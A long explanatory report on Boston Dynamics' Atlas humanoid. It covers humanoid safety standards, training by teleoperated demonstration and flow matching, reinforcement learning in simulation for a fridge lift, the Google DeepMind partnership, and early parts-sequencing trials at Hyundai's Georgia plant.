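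Agility has made similar choices. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the company's Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, steers around people, stops, or sits down when someone comes near. Two competing companies have arrived at nearly the same behaviour, which suggests the physics allows few alternatives.

### The unfinished safety standard

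There are no agreed rules yet for certifying such a robot. Existing standards cover industrial robots that don't have to balance. IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, identified stability as "the critical bottleneck" in writing standards for humanoids.

The main attempt is ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a parts supplier in the working group. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation. It still needs a wider round of comments and voting before final approval, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) reported in October that the rules were far from ready,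 while Boston Dynamics and others were already lining up orders.

Boston Dynamics is helping to write the standard through its employee Federico Vicentini, who helps lead the American delegation alongside people from Agility and a trade association. Standards bodies usually work this way because few other people know the machines well enough, but it lets makers help set requirements that their own products will have to meet.

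The draft leaves some gaps that matter for Atlas. It excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control, so it wouldn't cover a remotely steered walk like the one at CES. It also doesn't cover the hazards of freezers or extreme climates, although Atlas's lower limit of -20 °C would suit a frozen-food warehouse. The draft covers only the robot, and a second part, still to come, will cover installing robots in a workplace, where much of the danger comes from what the robot is carrying and who walks past.

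Other rules will take effect sooner. A new machinery regulation applies in Europe from early 2027, and DIN, the German standards institute, lists a project begun in January 2026 to adopt the ISO text there. China has published six national standards for humanoids that come into force on April 1, 2027. According to the article *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* in 北京日报 (Beijing Daily, 2026), they recommend that a robot near people move no faster than half a metre a second, about half a strolling pace. Most of the other requirements the article describes concern performance, such as a 90% success rate when picking up rigid objects with one arm.

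The ISO schedule fits Hyundai's fairly well, since the carmaker doesn't expect Atlas to begin sequencing parts in Georgia until 2028. But engineers have to settle the robot's brakes, sensors and safety computer well before then. If the final ISO text requires something Atlas lacks, Boston Dynamics will have to change robots it has already built or keep them behind a fence.

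## Teaching Atlas by demonstration

The policy that sorted roof mouldings at Hyundai's booth was trained through learning from demonstration. In this method, a person does the job many times, usually by steering the robot, and engineers train a policy to reproduce the person's movements. In August 2025, Boston Dynamics and Toyota Research Institute (TRI) jointly explained how Boston Dynamics does this with Atlas.

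Boston Dynamics and Toyota Research Institute had been partners since October 2024, even though Toyota competes with Hyundai. Gill Pratt, who leads the institute (Toyota Research Institute, 2025), had earlier run the DARPA programme behind the first Atlas. The partners trained a Large Behavior Model for the prototype Atlas. This is a single policy that learns from demonstrations of many tasks and takes a written instruction saying which one to do.

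Boston Dynamics divides the work into four steps. Operators record the tasks, staff clean and label the recordings, and engineers train one network on all the tasks together and test it on a suite of jobs. The team uses the test results to decide what to record in the next round.

### Recording a person's movements

The operator's virtual-reality headset shows the view from the two cameras in Atlas's head, redrawn to match where the operator is looking. Handheld controllers move the robot's hands the same distance as the operator's own. The headset also displays sensor readings, and the controllers pass on some sense of touch.

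In the first version, the operator wore one extra tracker, on the chest, and Atlas could crouch to the floor or stretch to a high shelf but couldn't take a step. The engineers then added a tracker to each of the operator's feet, which let Atlas copy the operator's stance and steps. Stance matters even for jobs that seem to involve only the hands. To take parts out of a tote on the floor, for example, Atlas has to stand with its feet apart and its knees bent to avoid bumping into the tote.

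A program called a model predictive controller keeps the robot upright. Many times a second, such a controller predicts how the robot's body will move over the next moments and calculates the joint forces needed to carry out the command without the robot falling or its limbs colliding. Boston Dynamics had used the same system for the parkour and dancing in its famous Atlas videos.

The trained policy sends its commands through the same controller. TRI says that one model has "direct control of the entire robot" and treats hands and feet almost identically, whereas earlier humanoids usually had separate systems for walking and for the arms. However, the model only sets targets for where the hands, feet, torso, neck and fingers should go. The controller, which engineers designed rather than trained, still turns those targets into forces and keeps the robot balanced.

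The company also recorded demonstrations on a test stand consisting of Atlas's upper body alone, with 29 of the full robot's 50 degrees of freedom. Its mechanics and software are identical to those of the full robot, so engineers can combine recordings from both. Because the stand has no legs, it can't fall over while an operator learns a task such as tying a rope. Operators made further recordings in simulation with the same headset. The training data also included TRI's own collection, much of it from pairs of robot arms fixed at a table.

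### Cleaning and labelling

Boston Dynamics says that high-quality demonstrations were critical, and it built software for reviewing recordings, rejecting bad ones and giving the operators feedback. It doesn't explain what a bad recording looks like, but TRI describes an example in a study from the month before, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025). Some of TRI's recordings began with the robot doing nothing, because the operator was slow to start or the control screen was slow to load. In simulation, policies trained on those recordings had trouble starting to move.

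Cutting the motionless part helped policies that did a single task, but the model trained on many tasks then started on the wrong task more often, which surprised the researchers. They left it in for the general training and cut it only from the later, task-specific training in simulation.

Labelling means attaching a written instruction to each recording. For its own recordings, TRI used one instruction written by a person and five rewordings from ChatGPT, so that the model wouldn't depend on one exact phrase. When recordings from other laboratories had no description, the team labelled them "do something useful".

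### Turning noise into a movement

The Atlas policy takes in images from the head cameras, proprioception (the robot's sense of its own joint positions, speeds and forces) and the written instruction. It outputs a plan of 48 actions. Each action gives the position of every finger joint, the rotation of the neck, and a position and orientation for the torso, each hand and each foot. If each position and orientation together take six numbers, an action has 45 numbers and a plan has 2,160.

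The network that produces them has 450 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. At two bytes each, they would take up 0.9 gigabytes, less than many phone games. The largest language models have hundreds of times as many parameters.

A network trained to copy people can fail when they do the same task in different ways. Suppose a post stands between the robot and a part, and half the operators reached round it to the left and half to the right. A network trained to give the single answer closest to all the recordings will average the two paths and send the hand into the post. Boston Dynamics' network avoids this by starting with random numbers and gradually turning them into one plausible movement. Some random starts lead to the left and others to the right, and either way the hand avoids the post.

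The method is called flow matching. In its usual form, the training program takes a recorded movement *a* and a set of random numbers *z* of the same size, and mixes them in a proportion *t* between 0 and 1:

x = (1 − t) × z + t × a

At *t* = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at *t* = 1 it is the recorded movement. The straight route from one to the other has the direction *a* − *z*. The network receives the mixture, the proportion and whatever the robot was sensing at that moment, and has to predict the direction. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the squared error:

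‖ predicted direction − (a − z) ‖²

Take a single number as an example. If the recording has the hand at a height of 30 centimetres and the random number is 10, the correct direction is +20. A quarter of the way along the route, the network receives the value 15 and should still output +20. It is trained on a huge number of these mixtures of recorded and random numbers. When the robot is working there is no recording, so the program starts with fresh random numbers. It uses the network to get a direction, moves the numbers a little that way, and repeats these two steps until it has a plan.

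Diffusion, the older method, is closely related. TRI's researchers added noise to recorded movements and trained their network to predict the noise so that the network could remove it in steps. Image generators turn static into pictures in the same way. Both companies used a diffusion transformer. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, works out how much each piece of its input should affect the others.

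### Planning 1.6 seconds ahead

Atlas carries out 30 actions a second, so a plan of 48 actions covers 1.6 seconds. The robot generally uses only the first 24, which take 0.8 seconds, then discards the rest and makes a new plan from fresh images. TRI's table-mounted arms worked at 10 actions a second, planned 16 at a time and replanned after 8, so the timings were the same. Planning ahead keeps the movement smooth, and replanning halfway keeps the robot from acting on very old images.

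However, if a part slips just after a new plan begins, the robot can take up to 0.8 seconds to react. An object dropped from one metre hits the floor in 0.45 seconds. Atlas can learn to pick up a dropped part, but with this timing it would rarely catch one. The robot has to correct its balance faster than that, which is one reason for keeping the separate controller.

The plan includes the time of each action, so engineers can make the robot work faster by shortening the gaps. Boston Dynamics compared the original speed with double and triple speed, and found that it could generally run policies 1.5 to 2 times as fast without much effect on how well they worked. A job that took the operator a minute would take Atlas 30 to 40 seconds, with no new recordings or training. This gain is probably important because people work slowly through a headset.

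Boston Dynamics acknowledges that some tasks can't be sped up because of their physics. To follow the same path in half the time, a hand needs four times the acceleration, and in a third of the time it needs nine times. Gravity stays the same, so a loose part that sat safely in the hand during the recording may slide or swing at the higher speed.

### The Spot Workshop

In the main demonstration, Atlas sorted parts for Spot. It took Spot's legs from a cart, folded them and put them on a shelf. It then took face plates from the cart, pulled out a bin on the bottom shelf and put the plates in it. When the cart was empty, Atlas turned to a blue bin behind it and moved the remaining parts by the handful into a tilting truck. The film is uncut, and one policy controlled the robot throughout.

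Each of these three stages began with a new written instruction, so the policy apparently did not work out for itself that the cart was empty and it was time to turn round. The company doesn't claim that it did. Splitting the job like this is sensible, but a factory would need another program to give the instructions.

The first versions of the policy couldn't cope when a part fell on the floor or the lid of the bin closed. The team recorded operators dealing with these accidents and retrained the network, without changing its design or writing any new code. In the finished video, researchers shut the lid of a box and slide the box across the floor while Atlas is working, and the robot adjusts. It isn't clear how well Atlas can handle kinds of accidents that the team didn't record.

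Boston Dynamics concludes that programming a new skill no longer takes an advanced degree. Its best evidence may be that the test stand used one policy for jobs such as tying a rope, spreading a tablecloth, flipping a barstool and handling a 22-pound (10-kilogram) car tyre. A programmer would struggle to describe in advance all the shapes a tablecloth can take, but an operator can demonstrate the task by spreading one.

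The company did not publish success rates for these tasks or the number of recordings used to teach each one. A long uncut film is better evidence than a short clip, because a robot that succeeded at 90% of its grasps and couldn't recover from a miss would complete 20 in a row only 12% of the time. The film is weaker evidence than that figure suggests, because Atlas could recover from misses and nobody outside the company knows how many attempts the team filmed.

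### What Toyota measured

TRI's study does report numbers, though for two robot arms at a table, not for Atlas. The researchers trained their model on about 1,700 hours of recordings. They made about 545 hours of these themselves, covering 532 tasks, and took the rest from other laboratories. They compared the model with policies trained on one task each, in 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. The people judging the real trials didn't know which policy was running, and they used a ghost image on a screen to put the objects back in the same places for each policy.

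The general model was most useful as a starting point. After fine-tuning, or further training on one task, it could match a policy trained from scratch while using only a third to a fifth as many demonstrations of that task. In a test where the robot had to set a breakfast table, the policy trained from scratch never finished, and a fine-tuned model did better with only 15% of the demonstrations.

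Results on other tasks were more mixed. On five long, unfamiliar jobs, including coring and slicing an apple, the fine-tuned model succeeded clearly more often on two and got clearly further through the steps on four. In simulation, it did clearly worse than the specialist at turning a cup upside down, and in 89 of 200 attempts the robot never left its starting position.

In the TRI team's tests on real robots, the general model without fine-tuning wasn't clearly better than a specialist in any of eight comparisons, and it was clearly worse in three. These results suggest that a factory robot will still need some training for its particular job, even if it uses the kind of single, do-everything policy that Boston Dynamics emphasizes for Atlas. The several days of preparation for the roof mouldings at CES are consistent with this.

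None of these figures shows whether such a robot is ready for a factory. The researchers made the tasks hard enough for policies to fail about half the time, because differences between methods are easiest to see there. They tried each policy 50 times on each real task in each set of conditions, which is a lot for robotics research but far too few to detect the difference between 99% and the 99.7% that Alberto Rodriguez says factory lines expect. After the trials, they discovered that a coding error had scaled some of the training data wrongly. A smaller repeat in simulation suggested that the error had made little difference in ordinary conditions and had made the model look slightly worse in unfamiliar ones.

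### The agreement with Google DeepMind

At CES in January 2026, Boston Dynamics announced a research partnership with Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of its former owner. Rodriguez said the company had needed a partner to help it develop new kinds of vision-language-action models. To make such a model, researchers normally take one already trained on enormous amounts of text and images and train it to produce robot movements as well. They hope it will be able to identify a watering can and its rough purpose even if none of the robot recordings used in training include one.

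Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* describes the current system. An action model turns images and instructions into motor commands. A separate reasoning model breaks a job into steps and coordinates with people and other robots. The reasoning model could supply instructions like those that started each stage of the Spot Workshop. A lighter version of the action model runs on the robot's own computer, for places without a reliable network.

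The deal gives Boston Dynamics these models and gives Google DeepMind advanced robots to develop them on. The joint research would take place at both companies and use a new fleet of Atlas robots, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Gemini Robotics models will power Boston Dynamics' Atlas*. The work is meant to cover many industrial tasks, starting with car manufacturing. Boston Dynamics gave no financial terms in its announcement. The two companies already had ties, since Google DeepMind had hired Aaron Saunders, Boston Dynamics' former chief technology officer, two months earlier to run its robot hardware engineering. Crowe said it was unclear at the time what the deal would mean for the work with Toyota.

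Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, told reporters at CES that a robot "can learn almost anything you can consistently demonstrate through teleoperation", except tasks that need sensors the robot doesn't have. Consistency is important too. If a skilled operator can do a job through the robot nine times out of ten, the hands and joints are good enough and the remaining problem is mostly software. If the operator keeps fumbling, recording more attempts won't help much.

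Google DeepMind made two large releases later in the year, both featuring a humanoid other than Atlas. On July 30, Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announced that one of DeepMind's models could for the first time control an entire humanoid, Apollo 2 from the American company Apptronik. When told to put a watering can in a green bin on the bottom shelf, the robot walked to a table, picked up the can, took a few steps and put it in the right place. Parada admitted that the robots still needed to move faster. The announcement mentions Boston Dynamics only in its thanks to partners.

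A companion post, Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, features Boston Dynamics' Spot rather than Atlas. The reasoning model directed Spot to fetch a packet of popcorn by calling Spot's existing functions for navigating and moving its arm. This tested the model's planning, while Spot's own software controlled the movement.

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the next version on November 10. The result most relevant to Atlas came from a rival carmaker, Mercedes-Benz, where Apollo 2 moved metal brackets from bulk containers into sequencing containers in the order the line needed, with a 96% success rate at plants in Hungary and Germany, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). Boston Dynamics chose almost exactly the same job for Atlas.

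A 96% success rate means one failure in 25, compared with about one in 330 at Rodriguez's standard. If the figure applies to each part, a robot would fill a ten-part cart without a mistake 66% of the time, compared with 97% at his standard. 凤凰网 notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long they took or the pace of the line. If there were 50 trials, with 48 successes, the true rate could be from about 86% to 99%. Even so, Google DeepMind has given a success rate for a humanoid working in a real car plant, while Boston Dynamics gave none for either the Spot Workshop or the CES demonstration.

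So the agreement doesn't seem to have produced much for Atlas in public yet. Eleven months is a short time for joint research that had not begun when the companies announced it, and they may have results they haven't shown. But what Google DeepMind learns from Atlas will probably help its other partners, including some that compete with Hyundai.

### Can a robot learn dexterity without touch?

In September 2025, Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published the best-known objection to this approach, an essay titled *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He argued that human skill depends on touch. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and people with numbed fingertips struggle to light a match even though they can see what they are doing. Brooks mainly criticized companies that hope to train humanoids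 on videos of people at work, because video doesn't record what the hands felt.

Teleoperation avoids part of this criticism. The recordings contain the robot's own movements, so nobody has to guess how a human hand's movements would translate to a mechanical one. Proprioception also provides a crude sense of touch, since fingers that stop closing early have probably met something.

The rest of the objection fits the August 2025 policy rather well. Boston Dynamics lists the policy's inputs as head-camera images and proprioception, with no separate signal from the touch sensors in the fingers. The operator gets some touch feedback through the controllers and may tighten a grip because they feel something, but the network has to learn to do the same without that information. The head cameras can't always make up for the missing touch signal, because the robot's hand often hides the part it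 is holding.

Boston Dynamics had already listed grip control with touch feedback among its next research topics in August 2025, and the production Atlas has touch sensors in its palms and fingers. By October 2026 the company was showing a new generation of the hand that can use drills and grinders, according to Europa Press' *Boston Dynamics muestra la nueva mano de su robot humanoide Atlas* (2026). Using power tools is a good test of grip strength and control but a weaker test of fine touch, because a drill has a large handle and stays in one position in the hand.

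Other robots have done delicate work without much sense of touch. TRI's arms sliced apples using cameras, the positions of their grippers and a written instruction, though their wrist cameras gave them a much closer view than Atlas has from its head. Robots running Google DeepMind's models have tied knots, sealed a plastic bag and put a bow on a gift box. These results count against the strongest version of Brooks's claim but don't settle the matter, since a robot can tie a knot in a video and still be far too unreliable for daily work.

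Even a Google DeepMind roboticist said in July 2026 that true dexterity was still a long way off, according to *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026). Brooks is probably right about human-level dexterity for now. Parts sequencing needs much less dexterity, because the parts are rigid, fairly large and easy to see. Screwing a bolt into a car's roof, Rodriguez's example, needs more, since people usually start a thread by feel.

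### The shortage of recordings

Language models learned from text that people had already written. No comparable record of robots' movements existed, so companies have to pay operators to produce the data, a process TRI's researchers call "inherently slow and expensive". Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. Watching TRI's 1,700 hours of recordings would take ten weeks.

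An hour of reading and an hour of robot movement aren't equivalent, so the ratio of about half a million to one is only a rough guide. A second of robot data contains several images and dozens of joint readings, while a second of reading covers about four words. But much of the robot data is repetitive. Still, no way of counting seems likely to close the gap.

Developers reply that the recordings only have to teach a robot to move, because a vision-language-action model gets its general knowledge from the internet. Parada says that the lighter Gemini model can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. That is a small number, but it applies to arms, not to a walking humanoid. At CES she said that Google DeepMind was also looking for ways for Atlas to handle objects it had never seen in training.

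Demonstrations can also be recorded more cheaply without a robot. TRI gathered more than 10,000 from people using handheld grippers. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies* (2026), a follow-up done with help from the institute's staff, examines which other kinds of data are worth mixing with robot recordings. Boston Dynamics has named first-person video as one candidate, and Brooks's objection about touch applies most strongly to it. The company can also have robots practise by trial and error in simulation, where an extra hour costs very little.

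TRI trained versions of the model on a quarter, half and all of its own tasks and then added the outside data. Performance on new tasks in simulation rose at each step. The outside recordings helped even though they came from different robots in other laboratories. More data was still helping at 1,700 hours, but the results don't show how much would be needed to reach factory reliability.

In the long run, the developers expect working robots to supply the data. In less than two hours, a thousand robots could record as many hours as TRI's whole collection. To match Goldberg's 100,000 years, 10,000 robots would have to run day and night for ten years, and most of their recordings would show the same few jobs. Hyundai's factories could provide more variety than most, and a Hyundai manufacturing executive said at CES that no company had more real-world data. But a factory's existing data mostly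 describes cars and parts, not how a robot should move its hands.

Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then letting them collect data as they work. Boston Dynamics is well placed to do this because it has a hand-designed balance controller and a parent company that wants the robots, but it still has to get Atlas working well enough for a factory to keep using it.

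## Training Atlas by trial and error in simulation

On May 18, 2026, Boston Dynamics released a video of the production Atlas bringing an engineer a drink. The robot squats, picks up a whole mini-fridge, carries it over with its torso turned 180 degrees, and puts it down so that he can take out a can. Atlas learned this movement through reinforcement learning, without needing an operator to record it. In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error against a score, usually in simulation.

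Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi, three members of the Atlas team, explain in a technical post about the lift that under most learned policies, robots rely on cameras, touch objects mainly with their fingertips and handle light things. The team members wanted to try the kind of awkward load that normally takes two people to lift in a factory.

### The animation and the score

The team began with a reference, which shows the policy roughly how to move. A teleoperated recording can serve as one, but the engineers used a simple animation because it let them include movements no human body can make. Because an animation contains no forces, it shows where the arms should go but not how hard to squeeze or how to stay upright when the fridge tips.

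The policy had to learn those things by maximizing a score. It earned points for staying close to the animation and for keeping the fridge in the grippers at the right position and angle. Meanwhile, the simulator pushed and pulled both the robot and the fridge.

The team hasn't published its scoring formula, but a related project has published its own. Boston Dynamics (2025) announced that February that it had begun working on reinforcement learning for Atlas with the Robotics and AI Institute, a research organisation led by Marc Raibert. They planned to share one training system, and one of their aims was for Atlas to handle heavy objects with its whole body. *ZEST* (Sleiman, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the two organisations, describes how an electric Atlas was taught to cartwheel, crawl and breakdance. Shane Rozen-Levy worked on both projects, so the two scoring formulas are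 probably similar.

In *ZEST*, the robot earns points at every moment for each of seven measures, such as the position of its torso and the angles of its joints:

points = exp(−¼ × (error ÷ tolerance)²)

The tolerance for the torso's position is 40 centimetres. A perfect match earns 1 point, an error of 40 centimetres earns 0.78, and an error of 80 centimetres earns 0.37. The robot gets another point for each moment it keeps going, and loses points for jerky movements or for straining its joints. If it strays too far from the reference, the attempt ends and it earns nothing more.

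### Millions of hours of practice

At first, the policy's corrections are close to random. The training program runs the policy, compares its score with a predicted score, and adjusts the network to make actions that did better than predicted more likely. Sleiman and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated robots at once and updated the policy about 7,000 times in ten hours on a single graphics chip.

That works out at 4,000 to 10,000 hours of simulated practice, a range because two of the paper's settings are inconsistent. Each simulated robot ran at only a tenth to a quarter of real speed, so the gain came from running thousands of them together. Atlas practised the fridge lift for millions of hours, at least a hundred times as long. One such chip would need nearly three months to simulate two million hours, so the fridge team presumably used many.

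*ZEST* also starts more practice attempts at the points where the robot keeps failing. For vigorous movements such as cartwheels, it adds a simulated supporting force that fades as the robot improves, much as a gymnastics coach gradually lets go. Without this support, training took about twice as long to reach the same success rate.

The finished network has about 240,000 parameters, based on its published dimensions, compared with the Large Behavior Model's 450 million. It also has a much narrower job, which is to add small corrections, 50 times a second, to the joint angles in the reference.

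### Feeling the weight

Rodriguez and colleagues write that the hardest part was adapting to the particular fridge the robot encountered, rather than seeing it or knowing how to lift it. A full fridge looks the same as an empty one, so Atlas adapts by feel, through proprioception.

In *ZEST*, each joint behaves rather like a spring, pushing harder the further it is from the angle the policy has commanded. If a joint pushes with 10 newton-metres per degree of error, a load that needs 30 newton-metres leaves it 3 degrees short, and one that needs 50 leaves it 5 degrees short. The policy receives both the actual angle and its own previous command, so it can respond to the difference without being given the weight. It can also react when the contents slide behind a closed door, which a camera could not detect.

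A robot relying on proprioception can't locate an object until it touches it. The fridge team varied the fridge's position in simulation so that Atlas could handle it being slightly out of place, but the engineers don't explain how Atlas determined where to start. In the *ZEST* tests, a G1, a small humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, climbed onto and off a box without seeing it. It succeeded on every attempt when it started within 10 centimetres of the expected distance and faced roughly the right way.

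Speaking to Koetsier, Alberto Rodriguez distinguished "physical intelligence", which covers balance and skilled movement, from "reasoning intelligence", which works out the steps of a job. The fridge lift is almost entirely a test of physical intelligence. A robot that had to find the fridge in an unfamiliar room would also need vision and some ability to plan.

### Why the simulation has to vary

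Simulations never reproduce friction, motor delays or sensor noise exactly, so a policy that works in simulation may fail on the real robot. Roboticists call this mismatch between simulation and reality the sim-to-real gap.

In simulation, the Atlas team varied the fridge's weight and position, the grip of the floor, the strength of the motors and the way the load settled between the arms and torso, a technique known as domain randomisation. If every simulated fridge weighed 60 pounds and stood on the same floor, the policy could score well by memorising one set of forces without using the joint readings, and a heavier fridge could then pull the robot over. When the weight changes from one attempt to the next, memorised forces stop working and the policy has to respond to the joint readings, so the real fridge becomes one more variation.

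*ZEST* changed the mass of each part of the robot by up to 10%, varied the friction and gave the robot random shoves. The researchers kept these changes moderate because too much variation made policies overcautious or too aggressive.

The simulator also has to model the robot accurately. Sleiman and colleagues trained two sets of policies for the G1, one with a model that accounted for the linkages in its waist and ankles and one with a model that ignored them. Both sets did about equally well in simulation. On the real robot, the policies trained with the linkages managed a cartwheel, a table-tennis routine and a climb down from a box, while those trained without them consistently failed at all three. Good results in simulation are therefore weak evidence that a policy will work on hardware.

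The production Atlas should have less of this problem, because its two types of actuator are both rotary and fairly easy to simulate. Its engineers say that if a behaviour looks good in simulation, it generally looks good on the robot. They can train a policy one day and test it on Atlas the next, then use what went wrong to adjust the training.

Other companies train their robots in much the same way. *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), from the rival humanoid maker Figure, describes training thousands of simulated robots with different physical properties and moving the policy to a real one without retuning. If Boston Dynamics has an advantage here, it probably comes from its hardware and how well it can model that hardware.

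### How heavy was the fridge?

News reports differ on how much weight Atlas lifted. Financial News' *Atlas Lifts and Carries a Refrigerator with Both Arms* (2026) puts the fridge in the film at 23 kilograms, or about 50 pounds. TechRadar's *We have not seen the limits of what Atlas can do* gives the same weight and reports that Atlas lifted 100 pounds in laboratory tests. eWeek's *Boston Dynamics Trained Humanoid Robot for Millions of Hours* gives 50 to 70 pounds for the training and more than 100 pounds for the lift.

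The engineers' post supports eWeek's figures. They trained the policy for loads of 50 to 70 pounds (23 to 32 kilograms), and the robot moved a loaded fridge weighing more than 100 pounds (45 kilograms). They don't give the weight of the fridge in the film. The reports probably describe different lifts, with the lighter one on camera.

The heavier lift is more impressive because the load was more than 40% above the top of the training range and the team had filled the fridge with loose objects from around the lab. The load also exceeded the robot's sustained rating of 30 kilograms, though not its 50-kilogram limit for brief lifts.

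Policies sometimes work outside the range they were trained on, but not reliably. The G1 trained on boxes 70 to 80 centimetres high and could still handle one of 55 centimetres, but it began to fail when the researchers moved its starting position beyond the training range. Atlas's 100-pound lift shows that its policy has some margin, but not how much.

### The move from model predictive control

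Earlier versions of Atlas lifted things by model predictive control, the method that also kept the robot balanced during its demonstration-trained work in 2025. In a simplified form, the problem the controller solves is to find the commands *u* that

minimise Σ cost(xₖ, uₖ), where xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ)

Here *x* is the state of the robot, *f* is the physics model that predicts the next state, and the cost rises as the robot departs from its task or starts to fall. The controller carries out the first command, measures what happened and solves the problem again.

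In Boston Dynamics' *Picking Up Momentum*, the hydraulic Atlas uses this method to carry a 7.5-kilogram plank and, in a separate test, a 15.9-kilogram bar. The engineers supplied a model of the object, so the controller could shift the robot's weight back before a heavy lift instead of waiting to react to the load.

The company describes the method's need for a model as its "curse". A simple model leaves out things that matter, and a detailed one can take too long to solve. If engineers entered the weight of a 45-kilogram fridge as 25 kilograms, the controller would plan to use about 200 newtons too little lifting force. The controller could correct the resulting errors, but it would still use the wrong weight in each new plan.

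Contact causes more trouble because the controller needs the timing of each hand or foot contact in advance, and Boston Dynamics' version handles contact only at the hands and feet. A robot that braces a fridge against its body may touch it in several places, and those places may change as the fridge slips. Reinforcement learning doesn't need contact times in advance, because the policy learns from whatever contacts occur during training.

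Sleiman and colleagues compared the two methods on six movements in simulation. Converted to degrees, the average errors in joint angle were:

| Movement | Model predictive control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 2.7° | 3.2° |
| Jog | 6.7° | 4.4° |
| Cartwheel | 13.6° | 5.0° |
| Handstand with a twist | failed | 8.4° |
| Roll on all fours | failed | 4.9° |
| Dance | failed | 5.5° |

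The older method was slightly better at walking, where the contacts are simple. The comparison probably favors reinforcement learning a little, because its developers ran the test and the older controller used contact times that were sometimes wrong. But the older method is hard to use partly because it has to be given those times.

The company had similar problems with Spot. According to Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning*, Spot used to evaluate dozens of predictions in under a millisecond and pick the best. This took a lot of computing power, and changing the selection rules to prevent one kind of fall could make the robot perform worse in other situations. A learned policy moves most of that computation into training.

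Boston Dynamics still uses physics models. Spot's new system combines a learned policy with a predictive controller. A November 2026 experiment that put Atlas on wheels also combined model-based motor control with whole-body reinforcement learning, according to Slashdot's *Boston Dynamics Adds Wheels to Atlas Humanoid* (2026).

### The motion-capture session and the fall

A reference can also come from a person in a motion-capture suit. For the *60 Minutes* programme in January 2026, correspondent Bill Whitaker wore one while he did jumping jacks, walked and gestured. More than 4,000 virtual Atlases then practised for six hours, contending with slippery floors, slopes and stiff joints, according to The American Bazaar.

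Software first has to fit the person's movements to a robot with different proportions. In *ZEST*, the software adjusts the timing as well as the size, because gravity is the same for bodies of any size. A jump enlarged by 10% has to last about 5% longer to look right and be physically possible.

The real Atlas fell over while attempting a duck walk, a walk in a deep squat. According to The Robot Report, Scott Kuindersma told the programme that the team loves such falls because they often reveal something it didn't know about the robot. Real falls can reveal what the simulator misses, since all 4,000 virtual robots run in the same one. If it models a deeply bent knee incorrectly, adding more copies won't expose the mistake, but one real fall might.

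### What the film leaves out

The engineers write that Atlas learned to move the fridge "very consistently", but they don't say how many times it tried or how often it failed. TechRadar reported that the robot did the job perfectly by the time the team ran the program on real hardware. That probably overstates its success, since the engineers describe testing on the robot and going back to adjust the training.

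Even when reports count attempts, the counts can be too small to show how reliable a robot is. The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot pulls off 360-degree spinning jump on wheels* (2026) reported that Atlas landed that jump on its first attempt, which is impressive but doesn't show how often it can repeat it. The G1 climbed up and down its box five times out of five, but a robot that succeeded only 55% of the time would still do that in about one of every 20 sets of five attempts.

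The team did not report results for other objects. They trained the policy on many versions of one fridge, and a washing machine or a sack of cement would bend, slip and balance differently. Each *ZEST* policy that ran on a real robot had learned a single movement, and the researchers did not test their multi-skill version on movements it hadn't been trained on. A factory may therefore need a new reference and more training for each awkward load. Boston Dynamics wants to cut that work to a day, but admits that the fridge took longer. The lift also didn't test the robot's new hands, because Atlas used older, sturdier grippers.

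Boston Dynamics has gathered better evidence for Spot. Before it sent Spot's learned walking policy to customers, it ran the policy on an internal fleet that logged more than 2,000 hours a week on stairs, on different floors and in simulated weather. Engineers recreated the falls in simulation and trained the policy on them. Even Spot's previous controller had averaged hundreds of hours between falls. Boston Dynamics has published no comparable figure for Atlas carrying a load.

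## Factory trials in Georgia

Boston Dynamics first tested the electric Atlas in factory work outside the laboratory in October 2025, at Hyundai's Metaplant in Georgia. In 2026 Hyundai opened a training centre for the robot on the same site. Atlas has mainly practised parts sequencing there, a job that usually takes less strength but more accuracy than carrying a fridge.

### Filling a cart in the right order

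Suppose the next five cars on a line need roof racks in this order: black, silver, black, long black, silver. Suppliers ship each type in its own container, so a worker walks between three containers and fills a cart, putting a black rack in the first slot, a silver one in the second and so on. At the line, another worker takes the next rack for each car without having to choose.

If the first worker forgets the silver rack for the second car and moves the later racks up a slot, the second car gets a black rack, the third gets a long one, the fourth gets a silver one and the fifth gets nothing. Four of the five cars then have a wrong or missing rack, even though none of the racks on the cart is defective.

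In an early test with engine covers, Boston Dynamics gave Atlas a list of the bins to move parts between, so the robot didn't have to work out the order itself. It had to find each bin, get the cover out and put it in the right place. In a factory, the software that tracks the cars would supply the list.

### Why Boston Dynamics started with this job

Zachary Jackowski wrote in a 2025 Boston Dynamics post that when Hyundai hasn't automated a job, there is a good reason. The Metaplant supports his point. Brent Stubbs, the plant's chief administrative officer, says in *Robots are everywhere in Hyundai’s Georgia plant, but they can’t do everything* (Hansen, 2026) that the general assembly area has more than 300 robots, where most plants might have 30. About 500 people still work among them. Some supervise the machines with tablets, while others work seat belts into position or check that buttons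 have snapped into place.

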